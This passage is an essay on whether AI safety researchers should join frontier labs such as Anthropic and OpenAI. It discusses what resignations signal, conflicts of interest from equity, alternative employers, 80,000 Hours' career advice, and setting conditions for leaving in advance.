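A safety researcher's departure is stronger evidence that a lab is careless if people are much more likely to leave careless labs than careful ones. Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of leaving a careless lab in a given year and a 10% chance of leaving a careful one. An outsider who began with even odds should then, after one departure, think it 75% likely that the lab is careless. A second departure would raise this to 90% if it were independent of the first, but friends often leave together, and one quarrel can drive out several people. If the first researcher had stayed, the outsider's estimate would have fallen only from 50%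 to about 44%.

Two departures from Anthropic in February 2026 show how easily outsiders can misread a resignation. Mrinank Sharma left with a public warning, writing that his safeguards team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked his letter for its vagueness. Fears similar to Sharma's led Dylan Scandinaro to leave Anthropic's safety staff the same month for its main rival, OpenAI, where he became head of preparedness. He warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there was a lot of work to do, according to VKTR's *A World in Peril*.

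A departure therefore counts for much more when the researcher states a reason. David Robinson, OpenAI's safety systems lead, cited the risks of rapid acceleration when he stepped down in autumn 2026 (LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026)). A researcher who can point to a particular decision has a larger *s*, because outsiders have more to check, but confidentiality often prevents researchers from being that specific.

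### Shares and friendships

One reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic when his work might show that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to accept the shares because he also cared about donations, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He said he might give up the shares later.

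An Anthropic employee replied that shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that status, colleagues and the fear of hurting people's feelings mattered much more. Another reader answered that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee may well be right about which pressures are stronger, but at a lab they mostly push in the same direction.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the conflict, because an employee who cares about the charities still has a strong reason to want a high share price. According to another commenter with knowledge of the scheme, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their shares. If an employee with $10 million in shares pledged half of them, charities would receive $20 million in total. If the share price halved before the donation, and the match fell with it, they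 would receive $10 million less.

A lab could pay its safety researchers entirely in cash. Carlsmith notes that their total pay would have to stay comparable to their colleagues', or strong researchers who also care about money would choose capability work. *Reasons for and against* considers the problem somewhat smaller at publicly traded companies, because staff can sell their shares. Anthropic's stock-market listing should eventually help its staff too.

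Giving up shares can make a warning more credible. Coxon left two months before any of his would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But holding shares may help a researcher persuade people inside the company. One of Carlsmith's readers suggested that colleagues might listen more readily to someone who would also lose money.

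Friendships can change a researcher's beliefs even when no money is involved. *Reasons for and against* predicts that most people's views will drift towards those of the people they talk to every day. A lab's staff may be more optimistic about safety than a newcomer, and they may be right. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success.

### Where else could they work?

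There are now many more AI safety jobs outside the frontier labs. 80,000 Hours lists government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks, university groups, and non-profits such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Staff at these organisations can usually challenge a lab's claims more freely than the lab's own employees can. Government bodies, at least, cannot match the labs' pay.

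Outside organisations rarely say how much compute each researcher gets, so any comparison with the labs is rough. Anthropic's safety research was using compute worth an estimated $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year in mid-2026, as given earlier. If 200 researchers shared it, which is a guess, each used $6 million to $9 million worth a year. OpenAI's further grant of $7.5 million to The Alignment Project would cover one such researcher's compute for about a year.

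A researcher who needs to train many large models will find it hard to do the same work outside a frontier lab. Being outside matters much less for theory, policy, or experiments on small models. Evaluators such as METR can sometimes avoid this difficulty, but only with a lab's permission.

### Career advice and its critics

80,000 Hours recommends some jobs at frontier labs in technical safety, governance, release policy and information security, but advises against most others unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up the arrival of extremely powerful AI. It also warns that companies have encouraged applicants for jobs that reduce catastrophic risk to try out for different roles.

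80,000 Hours revised its guide in 2024 to be more cautious about working for frontier labs, because events over the previous year had increased its concern (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024). Some critics think it should have gone further. *Anthropic's leading researchers* criticises 80,000 Hours for continuing to recommend Anthropic after the company turned towards selling models to Amazon and the military. Others want it to stop advertising any jobs at the labs, including safety jobs, which they see as public relations. 80,000 Hours says it does not advertise capability roles.

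It discloses a possible conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Applicants should take this connection into account, though it doesn't make the advice wrong, and much of the advice is unflattering to the labs.

80,000 Hours' current appeal to lab employees gives examples of OpenAI staff who pushed for change from inside and others who left. Current staff objected to the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, left to become chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left and founded the AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours chose to list these successes, so they show what is possible but not how often it happens.

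### What to settle in advance

Nobody can measure *c*, so a researcher with a good salary and likeable colleagues can always find a reason to think it is small. It helps to decide before taking the job what would be a reason to leave.

Carlsmith said publicly that he had agreed to get Anthropic's approval for writing about his work there, but could write freely about other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He said that being unable to do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He also thought Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the AI race on its own, and readers asked him what would justify that.

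This question is hard to answer beforehand. One reader quoted Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, as saying that if he ran an AI company, he couldn't base a decision to pause on a set level of capability, because it would depend on signs that the AI was malign and on what a pause could achieve. It is easier to set conditions for leaving one's own job. A researcher might decide to leave if managers move them mainly to capability work, if the company breaks a written safety rule and does not correct it within a month, or if it asks them to sign a non-disparagement clause.

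Such conditions can do harm if they trigger automatically, because a researcher who resigns during a crisis might leave just when colleagues need an ally. It would be better to raise the problem first, set a deadline for an answer, and leave if nothing changes. The deadline should not fall just after a large block of shares vests, because waiting for the money would be too tempting. The researcher also needs enough savings to live without the salary for a while, since a threat to leave isn't credible if they can't afford to carry it out.

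Researchers should write these conditions down, leaving out anything confidential, and give a copy to someone outside the company who owns none of its shares. That person can ask about them a year later, when the researcher may have forgotten them or explained them away. Telling a manager as well gives the company a chance to fix the problem while the researcher is still there.
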